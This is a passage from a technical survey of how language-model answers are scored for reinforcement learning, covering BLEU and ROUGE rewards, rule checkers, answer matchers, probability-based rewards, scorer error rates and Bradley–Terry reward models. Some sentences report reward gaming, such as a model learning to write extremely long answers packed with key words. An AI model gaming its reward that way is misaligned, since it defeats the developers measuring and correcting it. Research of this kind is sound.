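| ROUGE-L | 2.62 | 3.37 |
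| BERTScore | 2.47 | 3.49 |
| PrefBERT | 3.74 | 3.98 |
| Reward model with 3 billion parameters | 3.79 | 3.99 |

Training on ROUGE-L or BERTScore made both models worse, as judged by GPT-4. PrefBERT did about as well as a reward model that has 20 times as many parameters and scores answers without a reference.

Four of the authors also rated the larger model's answers to 150 prompts, without knowing which version had written them. They gave a 4 or 5 to 51% of answers after training with PrefBERT, about 42% with ROUGE-L, 41% with BERTScore and 38% before training. Only 32% got a 4 or 5 after training with the reward model, apparently because those answers averaged 710 words, compared with 258 for PrefBERT. PrefBERT's overall figure of 51% is lower than its score on each of the three sets of prompts that make up the total (55% to 60%), so at least one of those numbers must be wrong.

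### BLEU as a reward

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *BLEUBERI* that training with BLEU as the reward can work nearly as well as training with a reward model, even though BLEU is as crude as ROUGE-L, which makes a poor reward.

Chang and colleagues started with 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The site has no reference answers, so they had other language models write some. They then checked how often the person had preferred the answer with the higher BLEU score. The sample contained no ties, so random guessing would be right half the time.

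| How the program picks the better answer | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| Longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, five references from strong models | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The paper's introduction gives the largest model's score as 75.6% instead of 77.6%, so BLEU was either 1.4 or 3.4 points behind. The quality of the reference matters. With a reference from the weakest model, BLEU did worse than picking the longer answer. Gemini is a much stronger model, but its references were 4.5 times as long as the answers, and BLEU agreed less with people when the lengths differed a lot.

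Chang and colleagues collected 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, that had reference answers. They kept the 5,000 on which the untrained model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores, and trained three models on them with GRPO. The table shows averages over four tests of general requests, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The Llama model had some supervised fine-tuning before the experiment.

| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
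|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1 | 34.3 | 29.1 |
| Random rewards | 25.8 | 35.3 | not tested |
| BLEU reward | 33.8 | 44.6 | 32.2 |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 36.2 | 45.9 | 31.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, one pass | 32.2 | 40.0 | 33.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, as many steps as GRPO | 37.7 | 45.8 | 32.1 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, the BLEU reward produced most of the improvement that the reward model did, and it can be up to 48 times as fast to calculate. Random rewards hardly helped, so the gain did not come from GRPO alone. Supervised fine-tuning on the same references for the same number of steps (last row) did better than the BLEU reward on both Qwen models and about equally well on Llama. If a developer already has good references, these results give little reason to turn them into a reward instead of training on them directly.

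Two of the authors compared 120 pairs of answers from the 7-billion-parameter models, one trained with BLEU and the other with a reward model. One author judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the second did so in 52.5%. Both figures include ties, so the second author preferred the reward-trained model's answer in 47.5% of pairs. In an automatic check of factual claims against web searches, the BLEU-trained model did better on two of three sets of questions, and the two models were about level on the third. On creative tasks they scored almost the same, with 66.7 for the BLEU-trained model and 67.2 for the reward-trained one.

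### Why word overlap can be enough

A score that ranks Answer B above Answer A can still improve a model, partly because GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt. Only the order and spacing of those answers' scores matter, so it makes no difference that a BLEU score of 0.2 is good for a story and terrible for a one-line fact.

The answers in a group also tend to differ more obviously than A and B do. Before training, a model may ignore the request or wander off the subject. In one example from Chang and colleagues, Qwen was asked for headlines about bioenergy but produced a programming exercise about baskets of fruit, with some Korean mixed in. Any answer about bioenergy would share more words with the reference. BLEU can also reward correct facts and formatting. When a prompt asked for the world's population in 2000 in two languages, the better answer gained points for the figure "6.1"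 and for labelling each language.

Training on thousands of prompts averages out some of the remaining mistakes, much as Papineni and colleagues expected for comparisons between translation systems. It does not remove consistent mistakes. For example, if the references are always long and formal, the reward favours long, formal answers on every prompt.

The choice of prompts and references made a large difference in smaller experiments with 1,000 prompts. Qwen2.5-7B reached an average of 45.3 after training on the hardest prompts, those on which its BLEU scores had been lowest. It reached 40.7 with random prompts and 33.4 with the easiest, which was slightly below its score before training. With the hardest prompts but references from Gemini, it reached only 34.6. Those references averaged 670 tokens, but the model could write at most 512 during training, so it could not match their length.

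These conditions may also explain why ROUGE-L and BERTScore did so badly for Li and colleagues. Their models had already learned to follow instructions, so they made fewer of the gross errors that a crude score can detect. Many of the references were casual Reddit posts, some of which Li and colleagues suspect were poor or wrong. The measures themselves may not be the cause, since Chang and colleagues got results close to BLEU's when they used BERTScore with five references as the reward.

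All of these measures work poorly for mathematics. In a larger set of 18,219 Chatbot Arena comparisons, BLEU scores matched people's judgements much less closely on maths and reasoning than on writing or code. "1/2" and "0.5" are the same number but share no word, while a page of correct working with the wrong final number can match the reference almost perfectly. The rule checkers described earlier avoid both problems by comparing only the final answer.

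### Rewarding key words and style

Most of the words in a reference are not essential to its meaning, so another approach is to score only the ones that are. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, had GPT-4o-mini list the key points that an answer should cover and pick out short key words for each from the reference. These made up about 15% of its text. During training, a program finds the key words in a new answer and calculates, for each key point,

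LCS of the two lists of key words ÷ length of the longer list

The content reward is the average score over all key points. When there are several references, each key point is scored by its best match. A second reward covers style, using short programs that GPT-4o-mini writes to check features such as length and formatting. The final reward is the average of the content and style rewards.

Dividing by the length of the longer list discourages repetition, because extra key words in the answer make that list longer. When Jiang and colleagues instead rewarded the share of key words that appeared in the answer, the average score of a 3-billion-parameter model fell from 31.1 to 17.8. The model had learned to write extremely long answers that mentioned as many key words as possible.

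On five tests of open-ended requests, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 39.8 with the full method, 37.3 with a reward model, 36.3 with supervised fine-tuning on the same number of examples and 31.6 with BLEU. BLEU was therefore 5.7 points behind the reward model, compared with 1.3 in Chang and colleagues' main experiment. The tests and training data were different, and Jiang and colleagues chose their prompts at random instead of keeping the hardest, which may explain some of the difference between the two gaps.

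Key words do not solve the problem with the ice answers. Suppose the key words for the teacher's sentence are "less dense" and "liquid water". Answer B contains "liquid water" and gets a content score of 0.5, while Answer A contains neither phrase and gets 0. Extra references would help Answer A only if one of them used its words. Using three references instead of one raised the 3-billion-parameter model's average only from 30.7 to 31.1.

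## Deciding whether an answer means the same as the reference

A grader has to decide yes or no whether an answer means the same as the reference, but a word-overlap score only measures how similar their wording is. Setting a pass mark on the score doesn't solve this, because any mark low enough to accept the correct Answer A would also accept the false Answer B.

A scorer has to tell which differences between an answer and the reference matter. A rule checker uses fixed rules written by a programmer. An answer matcher is a language model that reads both answers and relies on what it learned in training. Some newer methods measure how probable the reference answer is after the reasoning of the model being scored, without comparing two answers.

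### Rule checkers

A rule checker extracts the final answer, normalises it, for example by removing spaces and formatting commands, and compares it with the reference. One common design tests whether the two strings are identical, then whether they are numbers that differ by less than a small tolerance, and then whether an algebra program can show that they are equal. The algebra step lets the checker accept (x + 1)² when the reference is x² + 2x + 1.

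Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model. The questions came from four maths datasets and one covering other subjects, such as physics and finance. They measured the checkers against GPT-4o's labels of which answers matched the reference, and these labels agreed closely with those of two people on a sample of 1,000. In the table, precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts.

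| Rule checker | Precision, maths | Recall, maths | Precision, other subjects | Recall, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 1.00 | 0.78 to 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 1.00 | 0.86 to 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face (Math-Verify) | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.88 to 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.47 |

An answer that a rule-based checker accepts is almost certainly right, but outside mathematics these checkers reject about half or more of the right answers. Even in mathematics they miss some simple equivalences. In one example from Huang and colleagues, the reference was π/4 and the model gave the same angle as 45°. The checkers also missed a larger share of right answers from stronger models, because those models solve harder questions whose answers are more complicated to write.

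A checker with near-perfect precision doesn't necessarily catch nearly every wrong answer. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right. A checker with a recall of 0.95 accepts 760 of those right answers. If its precision is 0.99, it also accepts about 8 wrong answers, which is 4% of the 200 the model got wrong.

To find out which formats cause the rejections, Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a space or a full stop. Xin then tested four configurations of widely used checkers on them. Any rejection is therefore a mistake, and nobody has to judge the answers by hand.

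| Configuration | Equivalent rewrites accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify, reading plain expressions | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation (74.1%) |
| Math-Verify, reading LaTeX (the default) | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation (93.0%) |
| Three-step comparison: string, number, algebra | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions (52.0%) |
| String rules from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation (50.3%) |

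Models usually write formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language. The two Math-Verify rows are settings of the same library, yet they disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. A published accuracy therefore depends on which setting was used, which Xin says papers almost never report. The three-step checker made no wrong decisions on these rewrites. Its 12.7% loss came from crashes and other failures to return a verdict.

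The percentages are not directly comparable, because Xin scored each configuration only on the kinds of rewrite it is meant to handle. The number of pairs therefore ranged from 22,953 to 31,266. About 2,000 of the reference answers were synthetic. Without them, acceptance ranges from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the three-step checker moves slightly ahead of the string rules. Real models also add stray full stops less often than the audit did, so the results don't measure how many points a model would lose.

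The three-step checker could also accept wrong answers. Its numerical tolerance is one part in 10,000, so it accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000. When Xin tried answers that were off by one, it rejected every one it judged if the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one if the reference was 10,000 or more. This tolerance would be harmless for a question about a year, but not for one that asks for an exact count of a large set.

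Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, add that the extraction step alone can move scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points. They also cite an audit by Xu and colleagues, which found that 38.5% of 226,000 responses rejected by a rule checker were correct. The share of all correct answers that the checker rejected can't be calculated from this figure alone, because it also depends on how many correct answers the checker accepted.

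### Answer matchers

It would take too long to write a rule for every pair of equivalent answers, such as π/4 and 45°, and no set of rules could cover ordinary sentences. An answer matcher is given the question, the reference and the response, and checks whether the response means the same as the reference in that context. A judge is given only the question and the response, so it has to work out the right answer itself.

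Chandak and colleagues compared these methods on the hardest problems in MATH. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer the problems freely, took the verdicts of a rule checker as the truth, and measured how well each other method agreed with it. Their measure, Scott's pi, corrects for agreement by chance:

Scott's pi = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share of answers marked right, averaged over the two graders. If p is 0.5, chance agreement is 50%, so a Scott's pi of 0.97 means the graders agree on 98.5% of answers, and a pi of 0.72 means they agree on 86%.

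| Method | Scott's pi |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) as matcher | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 (1.7 billion parameters) as matcher | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 as judge, without the reference | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, with each option judged separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze, comparing the probabilities of the options | 0.07 |

Seeing the reference made far more difference than the size of the model. A 1.7-billion-parameter model that saw the reference graded better than a model almost 400 times as large that didn't. The row in which the model judged each option separately shows why average accuracy is a poor test of a grader. That method estimated the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the matchers' 52%, but often disagreed with them about which answers were right.

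The ground-truth labels in this comparison came from Math-Verify, which rejects many equivalent rewrites in Xin's audit. A matcher that correctly accepted an answer Math-Verify had wrongly rejected would have scored lower, so the matchers may be slightly better than the table suggests.

No rule-based checker can provide the ground truth for questions with answers in ordinary language, so Chandak and colleagues graded 800 responses by hand. The responses came from four leading models of the time and answered questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The graders used web searches and calculators and spent more than a minute on each response. For the analysis, the researchers kept 493 MMLU-Pro questions and 126 GPQA-Diamond questions that both graders thought were specific and had only one right answer.

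On both sets, matchers such as DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Scout agreed with a human grader about as well as two human graders agreed with each other. Qwen3-4B came close. Judges without the reference did worse, and multiple choice did worse still. More than 80% of the strongest judges' errors were false positives, where they accepted wrong answers.

This comparison somewhat favours the matchers. The questions were too specialised for the human graders to answer unaided, so the graders, like the matchers, compared each response with the reference. If a reference was wrong, both would make the same mistake, and a judge that graded the response correctly would seem wrong.

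Matching has only recently become this reliable. In the same tests, Llama 2 7B Chat, a model from 2023, agreed with the human graders only about as well as multiple choice did. When Chandak and colleagues switched between newer matchers, the ranking of the tested models hardly changed, and they found no sign that a matcher favoured its own answers. They did not test whether a model could fool a matcher on purpose, for example with a vague answer or several answers at once.

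Rules and matchers also work well together. Huang and colleagues ran a rule checker first and gave only the answers it rejected to a small reasoning model. On one maths dataset, the rules alone accepted 93.5% of right answers and the small model alone accepted 77.4%, partly because it overthought easy cases. Together they accepted 96.8%, while precision fell only from 0.995 to 0.986. On the hardest dataset, recall rose less, from 0.877 to 0.903, and precision fell more, from 0.988 to 0.954.

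### When a direct check is easier than matching

Matching works badly if a question has many right answers with different meanings. Chandak and colleagues give the example of asking for a graph that contains a cycle. A graph here is a set of points joined by lines, and a cycle is a route along the lines that returns to its start without using any line twice. Suppose the reference is a triangle and the model answers with a square. Both are right, but a matcher that compared them correctly would reject the square because it is a different graph.

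A program can easily check the square without a reference by following the lines from point to point and looking for a route back to a point it has already visited. This takes time roughly proportional to the size of the graph. Comparing two graphs is more complicated, even when only one graph is right, because the model may have labelled the points differently. There are more than 3.6 million ways to pair the points of two ten-point graphs, although good algorithms avoid trying them all.

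A direct check is better when the question states a condition that a program can test. For example, a program can check an answer to 2x + 3 = 7 by putting the proposed x into the equation. The question "What is the capital of France?" contains nothing to test an answer against, so the checker needs a reference or knowledge of its own.

### Using the probability of the reference as a reward

An answer matcher is a second model that has to run throughout training. To avoid this, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, use the policy's own probabilities. In their method, VeriFree, the policy π reads a question x, writes its reasoning z and stops before giving an answer. The program then adds the reference answer y* and calculates how likely the policy was to write it:

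VeriFree reward = π(y* | x, z)

If only one string counts as right, this reward has the same average as exact matching. For a given piece of reasoning, the average score from exact matching is

Σ π(y | x, z) × (1 if y = y*, otherwise 0) = π(y* | x, z)

where the sum runs over all possible answers y and every term except one is zero. VeriFree also gives a steadier signal. If the policy would write the reference 30% of the time after some reasoning, exact matching gives a reward of 1 on three tries out of ten and 0 on the others, while VeriFree gives 0.3 every time.

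The equality fails when several strings are right. Suppose the reference is "8/5" and, after sound reasoning, the policy writes "1.6" with probability 0.9 and "8/5" with probability 0.08. It is right 98% of the time, but its reward is only 0.08. Equally sound reasoning that uses fractions might get a reward of 0.9, so training would favour fractions for no good reason. The method can still work because reasoning that leads to a wrong answer would probably get a reward below 0.08.

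VeriFree did about as well as training with an answer matcher. On MMLU-Pro, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 33.3% before training, 46.9% after training with VeriFree and 47.0% after training with a matcher. However, these scores come from multiple-choice questions, so they do not show whether VeriFree made the model's wording less varied.

VeriFree multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the reference, so one unlikely token can make the score very low. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a three-token reference with probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9. The product is 0.0063, and raising the first probability to 0.05 makes it five times as large. The difference between 0.01 and 0.05 may mean only that the model slightly preferred a synonym. RLPR uses the average instead, which rises from 0.537 to 0.55.

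As in BERTScore, averaging over tokens is a weakness here because one decisive word hardly affects the result. Suppose the policy gives a probability of 0.9 to each of the nine words other than "less" in the teacher's sentence. If "less" gets a probability of 0.99 after good reasoning and 0.01 after bad reasoning, the product of the ten probabilities falls from 0.38 to 0.004, but their average falls only from 0.91 to 0.81.

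RLPR also subtracts the score r₀ that the reference gets without any reasoning, and limits the result to between 0 and 1:

RLPR reward = r − r₀, or 0 if that is negative

If the policy gives the reference answer a probability of 0.5 without reasoning and 0.8 with it, the reward is the difference, 0.3. The subtraction removes credit for references that are easy to guess.

Yu and colleagues compared this kind of score with human verdicts on 50 maths prompts and 50 general ones, each with both right and wrong responses. On the general prompts, a rule checker had an AUROC of 0.61 and a trained answer matcher 0.69, while Gupta and Joshi put the probability score at about 0.90. In training, replacing the average with the product cut accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, from 55.4% to 33.5%. VeriFree reduces this problem by leaving out questions with long references.

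Neither method looks at the answer that the policy actually gives. Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, score that answer, a, by how likely the reference is after the kind of reasoning that leads to a. The program samples M pieces of reasoning, s₁ to s_M, and calculates

reward(a) = Σ π(a | s_j) × π(y* | s_j) ÷ Σ π(a | s_j)

where both sums run over the samples and each probability also depends on the question. This is an average of the reference's probability, in which reasoning that is more likely to produce a counts for more.

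One of their questions is "Is quantum physics deterministic?", and the reference answer is "No". The table gives invented probabilities for three answers after three pieces of reasoning.

| Reasoning | "No" | "Quantum physics is not deterministic." | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concludes that it is not | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Also concludes that it is not | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Concludes that it is | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
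| Reward for the answer | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.04 |

The full sentence's reward is (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.01 × 0.01) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.55. The reference gets the same reward, whereas exact matching would give the full sentence nothing. Xiao and colleagues prove that the average reward over all answers still equals the chance of an exact match, so the method spreads the same total reward over more wordings. Each training update treats the rewards as fixed numbers, so it can make both the full sentence and "No" more likely.

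The reward depends on which answers tend to follow from the same reasoning, and such answers don't always have the same meaning. Another problem was to count the positive multiples of 7 below 1,000 that end in 3. The right answer, 14, received 0.752, and 94 received almost nothing, but the wrong answer 13 received 0.313. Xiao and colleagues regard this as useful partial credit for a near miss. Yu and colleagues similarly argue that if the reference is 200, 199 is generally a better answer than 1. Giving partial credit may well help a model learn, but it turns the score back into a measure of similarity.

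Piao and Park (2026) test such rewards fairly directly in *GeneralThinker*. They trained models on the same data, using either a right-or-wrong reward or the log probability of the reference answer. Average accuracy was almost the same on maths and science tests (31.48% and 31.49%), but on general tests it was 36.37% with the probability reward and 34.56% with the right-or-wrong reward. The gain came in the subjects where rule-based checkers miss the most right answers.

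### How scorer errors distort accuracy

A scorer that gives yes-or-no verdicts can make two kinds of mistake. The false-positive rate, FP, is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and the false-negative rate, FN, is the share of right answers it rejects. If a model's true accuracy is a, the scorer accepts a share 1 − FN of the right answers and a share FP of the wrong ones:

observed accuracy = a × (1 − FN) + (1 − a) × FP = FP + J × a

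Here J = 1 − FP − FN, which is Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect scorer and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information.

If a scorer has a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 5%, J is 1 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.85. A model with a true accuracy of 20% then has a reported accuracy of 10% + 0.85 × 20% = 27%, and a model with a true accuracy of 90% has a reported accuracy of 86.5%. The scorer therefore overstates the weak model's accuracy and slightly understates the strong model's, which shrinks the difference between them from 70 points to 59.5. In training, the average difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer likewise shrinks from 1 to J.

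Real scorers can be much worse than this. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements by Cai and colleagues on 500 MATH problems, where a rule-based checker had no false positives and 10.4% false negatives, while a language model used as a checker had 33.6% false positives and 16.2% false negatives. J is about 0.90 for the rules and 0.50 for the model, so a true accuracy of 20% would appear as 18% under the rules and 44% under the model.

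If the two rates are known, an evaluator can recover the true accuracy by turning the formula round:

a = (observed accuracy − FP) ÷ J

For the 27% above, this gives (0.27 − 0.10) ÷ 0.85 = 0.20. The correction removes the bias, but dividing by J magnifies random error. With 1,000 questions, the standard error rises from 1.4 points for the observed 27% to 1.65 points for the corrected 20%. A perfect scorer would have a standard error of 1.26 points, and this scorer would need about 1,700 questions to match it.

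The error rates are also estimates. Suppose people check 200 wrong answers and find that the scorer accepted 20, then check 200 right answers and find that it rejected 10. The estimated false-positive rate is 10%, with a standard error of 2.1 points. Each point of error in this rate changes the corrected accuracy by (1 − a) ÷ J, or 0.94 points, while each point of error in the false-negative rate changes it by only a ÷ J, or 0.24 points. Including the uncertainty in both rates, as well as the sampling error from the test questions, raises the standard error of the corrected accuracy to 2.6 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 15% to 25%. Adding more test questions cannot bring the standard error below 2 points, because most of the remaining error comes from the small sample of wrong answers that people checked.

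The scores alone are not enough to work out the scorer's error rates. An observed 27% could come from a perfect scorer and a model that is right 27% of the time, or from the imperfect scorer and the model above. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a related result for training, where the available observations are in general not enough to detect the wrong answers that a scorer accepts. Estimating the error rates therefore requires checking a sample of the scorer's verdicts by other means.

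The formula also assumes that the two rates are the same for every model, which is often false. Suppose two models each answer 60% of questions correctly, but one writes simple answers and the other writes complicated ones. A rule checker accepts 95% of the first model's correct answers and 78% of the second's. With no false positives, their reported accuracies are 57% and 47%. Correcting both with the same value of J would leave a gap between two equally good models.

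### What a yes-or-no verdict hides

Even a scorer with a J of 1 needs a definition of "right". *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) sorts answers into eight classes by their relation to the reference, and illustrates several of the classes with the request "Name three cities in Europe". The table uses "Paris, Rome and Madrid" as an invented reference.

| Class | Example |
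|---|---|
| Exact | Paris, Rome and Madrid |
| Equivalent | The capitals of France, Italy and Spain |
| Alternative-correct | Berlin, Oslo and Prague |
| Overinclusive, valid | Paris, Rome and Madrid, which are all capitals |
| Partial | Paris and Rome |
| Overinclusive, invalid | Paris, Rome, Madrid and Cairo |
| Invalid | Cairo, Lima and Tokyo |
| Contradictory | Europe has no cities |

The classes are ordered roughly from best to worst, with the first three counted as equally good. Yotkova and colleagues describe this order as a design choice that others may want to change. For instance, a list that omits some of a patient's drug allergies could be more dangerous than one that includes an extra drug.

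They then had three models answer 1,000 questions from older tests, with the multiple-choice options removed, and people assigned each answer to a class. The next table shows each model's accuracy under three definitions of a right answer, calculated from their counts.

| Classes accepted as right | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact and equivalent | 38% | 32% | 34% |
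| Those, plus alternative-correct and overinclusive but valid | 83% | 53% | 81% |
| Those, plus partial | 86% | 78% | 88% |

GPT-4o's accuracy more than doubles between the first two rows, although its answers are the same. Gemini gave far more partial answers than the other models, so it is 30 points behind GPT-4o if partial answers count as wrong but only 8 points behind if they count as right. Counting them as right also puts Qwen ahead of GPT-4o. A single accuracy figure depends on all of these decisions, which usually go unstated.

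A graded score could keep some of this information. Yotkova and colleagues built one called context-aware precision (CAP). It is based on entailment, which Kuhn and colleagues used to group answers by meaning. CAP combines the question with each answer to form a full statement, then runs an entailment model in both directions. The score for each direction is the probability of entailment plus 0.3 times the probability that the first statement neither entails nor contradicts the second. CAP weights the direction from the reference to the answer at 0.85 and the reverse at 0.15.

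Given two answers from classes of different rank, CAP scored the better one higher 78% of the time, compared with 52% for BLEU and 56% for BERTScore. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. But CAP gives low scores to alternative-correct answers, such as "Berlin, Oslo and Prague", because they neither entail the reference nor follow from it.

It also overrates partial answers. The reference entails "Paris and Rome", so with a perfect entailment model, that answer scores 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.895. A full answer that adds a true detail entails the reference but does not follow from it, so it scores 0.85 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.405. In the tests, CAP ranked a full answer with valid extra detail above a partial one only 16% of the time.

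## Scoring quality without a reference: preference models and judges

Answer matchers and CAP need a reference that a good response should agree with, and many requests have none. Suppose someone asks, "A friend hasn't repaid the £200 I lent them last year. What should I do?" One reply suggests sending a friendly reminder with a date for repayment. Another suggests writing off the money and never lending to that friend again. Both could be good advice, so neither can serve as the reference. Essays and summaries have a similar problem. A news article shows which statements in a summary are true, but not which facts a 60-word summary should include.

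Without a reference answer, the score has to come from a judgement of quality. Developers often show people two answers, ask which is better, and train a reward model to score the preferred answers higher. They can also give a judge written instructions for rating or comparing answers.

### Comparing instead of rating

To rate the reminder reply from 1 to 10, a reader needs their own standard for what a 7 looks like. Suppose a generous reader would give the two replies 8 and 7, and a strict one would give them 5 and 4. Both think the first is better, but if the strict reader rates only the first reply and the generous reader only the second, the worse reply gets the higher score, 7 to 5. When one reader compares both replies, the reader's strictness cancels out because it affects both equally.

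In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when three law students rated legal analyses from 1 to 5. The students' exact scores agreed little better than chance, but all three ranked the three prompts used to generate the analyses in the same order. Averaging over 20 cases per prompt also contributed to this agreement.

A vote for the reminder does not show how much better it is than the other reply, or whether either is good. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from six for four answers to 120 for 16. Scoring each answer separately avoids comparing every pair.

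### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a score s, and the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If the reminder reply scores 2.4 and the other scores 1.4, the gap is 1 and the chance is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.37), or 73%.

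To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its final layer with one that outputs a single number. They run it on both answers in a pair and calculate

loss = −log P(preferred answer beats the other)

| Score of the preferred answer minus the other | Predicted chance of that choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |

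Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. Each vote pushes the preferred answer's score up relative to the other's, with a strength of one minus the chance the model gave that vote. The strength is 0.73 if the model scored the preferred answer one point lower than the other, and 0.27 if it scored it one point higher. If 73 people out of 100 prefer the reminder, the pushes balance when its score is one point higher, because 73 × 0.27 equals 27 × 0.73.

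The formula puts all answers on a single scale. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A must lead C by 2, and 88% of people should prefer A to C. The formula therefore rules out cycles, in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) looked for cycles in the choices of four judges. It found cycles in at most 1.7% of the triples it could check, but it could check only 15% to 46% of all triples. In the rest, the judge's choice on at least one pair changed when the summaries swapped places.

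### What the number does not mean

A Bradley–Terry score has no natural zero. Adding 5 to the score of every reply about the loan leaves the differences between those scores unchanged, so the predicted preferences and the loss stay the same. The model could also subtract 3 from the score of every reply to another question without changing either. A score of 2.4 therefore doesn't show that a reply is good, or that it is better than a reply to a different question that scored 1.9. GRPO avoids this problem by subtracting the average reward for answers to the same question from each answer's reward.

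The votes also cover only the kinds of answers that people compared. Suppose every reply in the training pairs had between 50 and 300 words, and the longer one usually won. A network whose score rises steadily with length would fit those pairs well, but it might also give a very high score to a rambling reply of 5,000 words. No training pair would show that this score was wrong.

### Judges that rate, compare and reason

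The simplest judge reads one answer and writes a number. Many answers then get the same number, which makes them hard to rank. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, avoided most ties by averaging the digits 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. If a judge gives 3 a probability of 0.1, 4 a probability of 0.5 and 5 a probability of 0.4, the score is 4.3.

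Other judges read two answers and name the better one. This avoids ties but can force a choice between answers that hardly differ. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models both rate and compare the answers in 29 pairs of good answers. When the models rated each answer separately, the average scores within a pair differed by only 0.19 points out of ten for one model and 0.36 for the other. When they compared the two answers directly, they still picked winners, often by a large majority over repeated runs.

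A reward model that outputs only a number can't work through a calculation step by step before scoring an answer. A generative reward model first writes out its reasoning, then gives a score or verdict that depends on what it has written. Developers can prompt a general model to do this, or train a model with reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 whenever its verdict matches a recorded preference. That reward depends only on the verdict, so the written reasoning can be poor even when the verdict is right.

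### Long answers

*Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared these kinds of scorer on answers averaging about 3,000 tokens. For open questions, questions about retrieved documents, chat and writing tasks, the scorer had to pick the best of four answers, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. For maths, it had to pick the right answer from two. The judges in the table chose from all the candidate answers at once.

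| Scorer | Overall | Writing | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 3 billion parameters (single number) | 74.9 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| GPT-4.1 (judge) | 74.6 | 78.1 | 78.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 (judge) | 74.4 | 79.4 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (judge) | 73.6 | 72.2 | 90.2 |
| GPT-4o (judge) | 60.9 | 56.9 | 73.1 |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the table is a better guide to the methods than to what current models can do. A small model trained only to score did as well as much larger general ones. Huang and colleagues attribute Gemini's 90% in maths to written reasoning, but GPT-4.1 did no better in maths than the small reward model, so reasoning can't be the whole explanation.

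Judges did much worse when they rated each answer separately. GPT-4.1 fell from 74.6 to 53.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 73.6 to 40.8, partly because the benchmark counts a tie for first place as a mistake. Claude Opus 4 may be an exception. Its reported total fell to 58.9, but its results on the five kinds of task average about 73, so at least one of those figures must be wrong.

For everything except maths, GPT-4o wrote criteria and scored the answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed the winner. No people chose the best answers. When GPT-4o later had to pick directly from the four answers, it chose the official winner only 47% to 60% of the time, depending on the task. A score of 75 therefore measures agreement with one particular selection procedure.

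The experiments also tested scorers on inputs unlike their training data. Three judges trained mainly to choose between two answers gave unusable output in 8% to 69% of cases when they had to choose from four. Single-number models handled a change in length better, scoring long answers about equally well whether they were trained on short or long ones, but they were sensitive to the position of a mistake. When Huang and colleagues hid false or harmful sentences in answers of up to 8,000 tokens, a Skywork model detected them more often near the end. GPT-4o missed more of them in the middle, and more as the answers got longer.

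### The order of the answers

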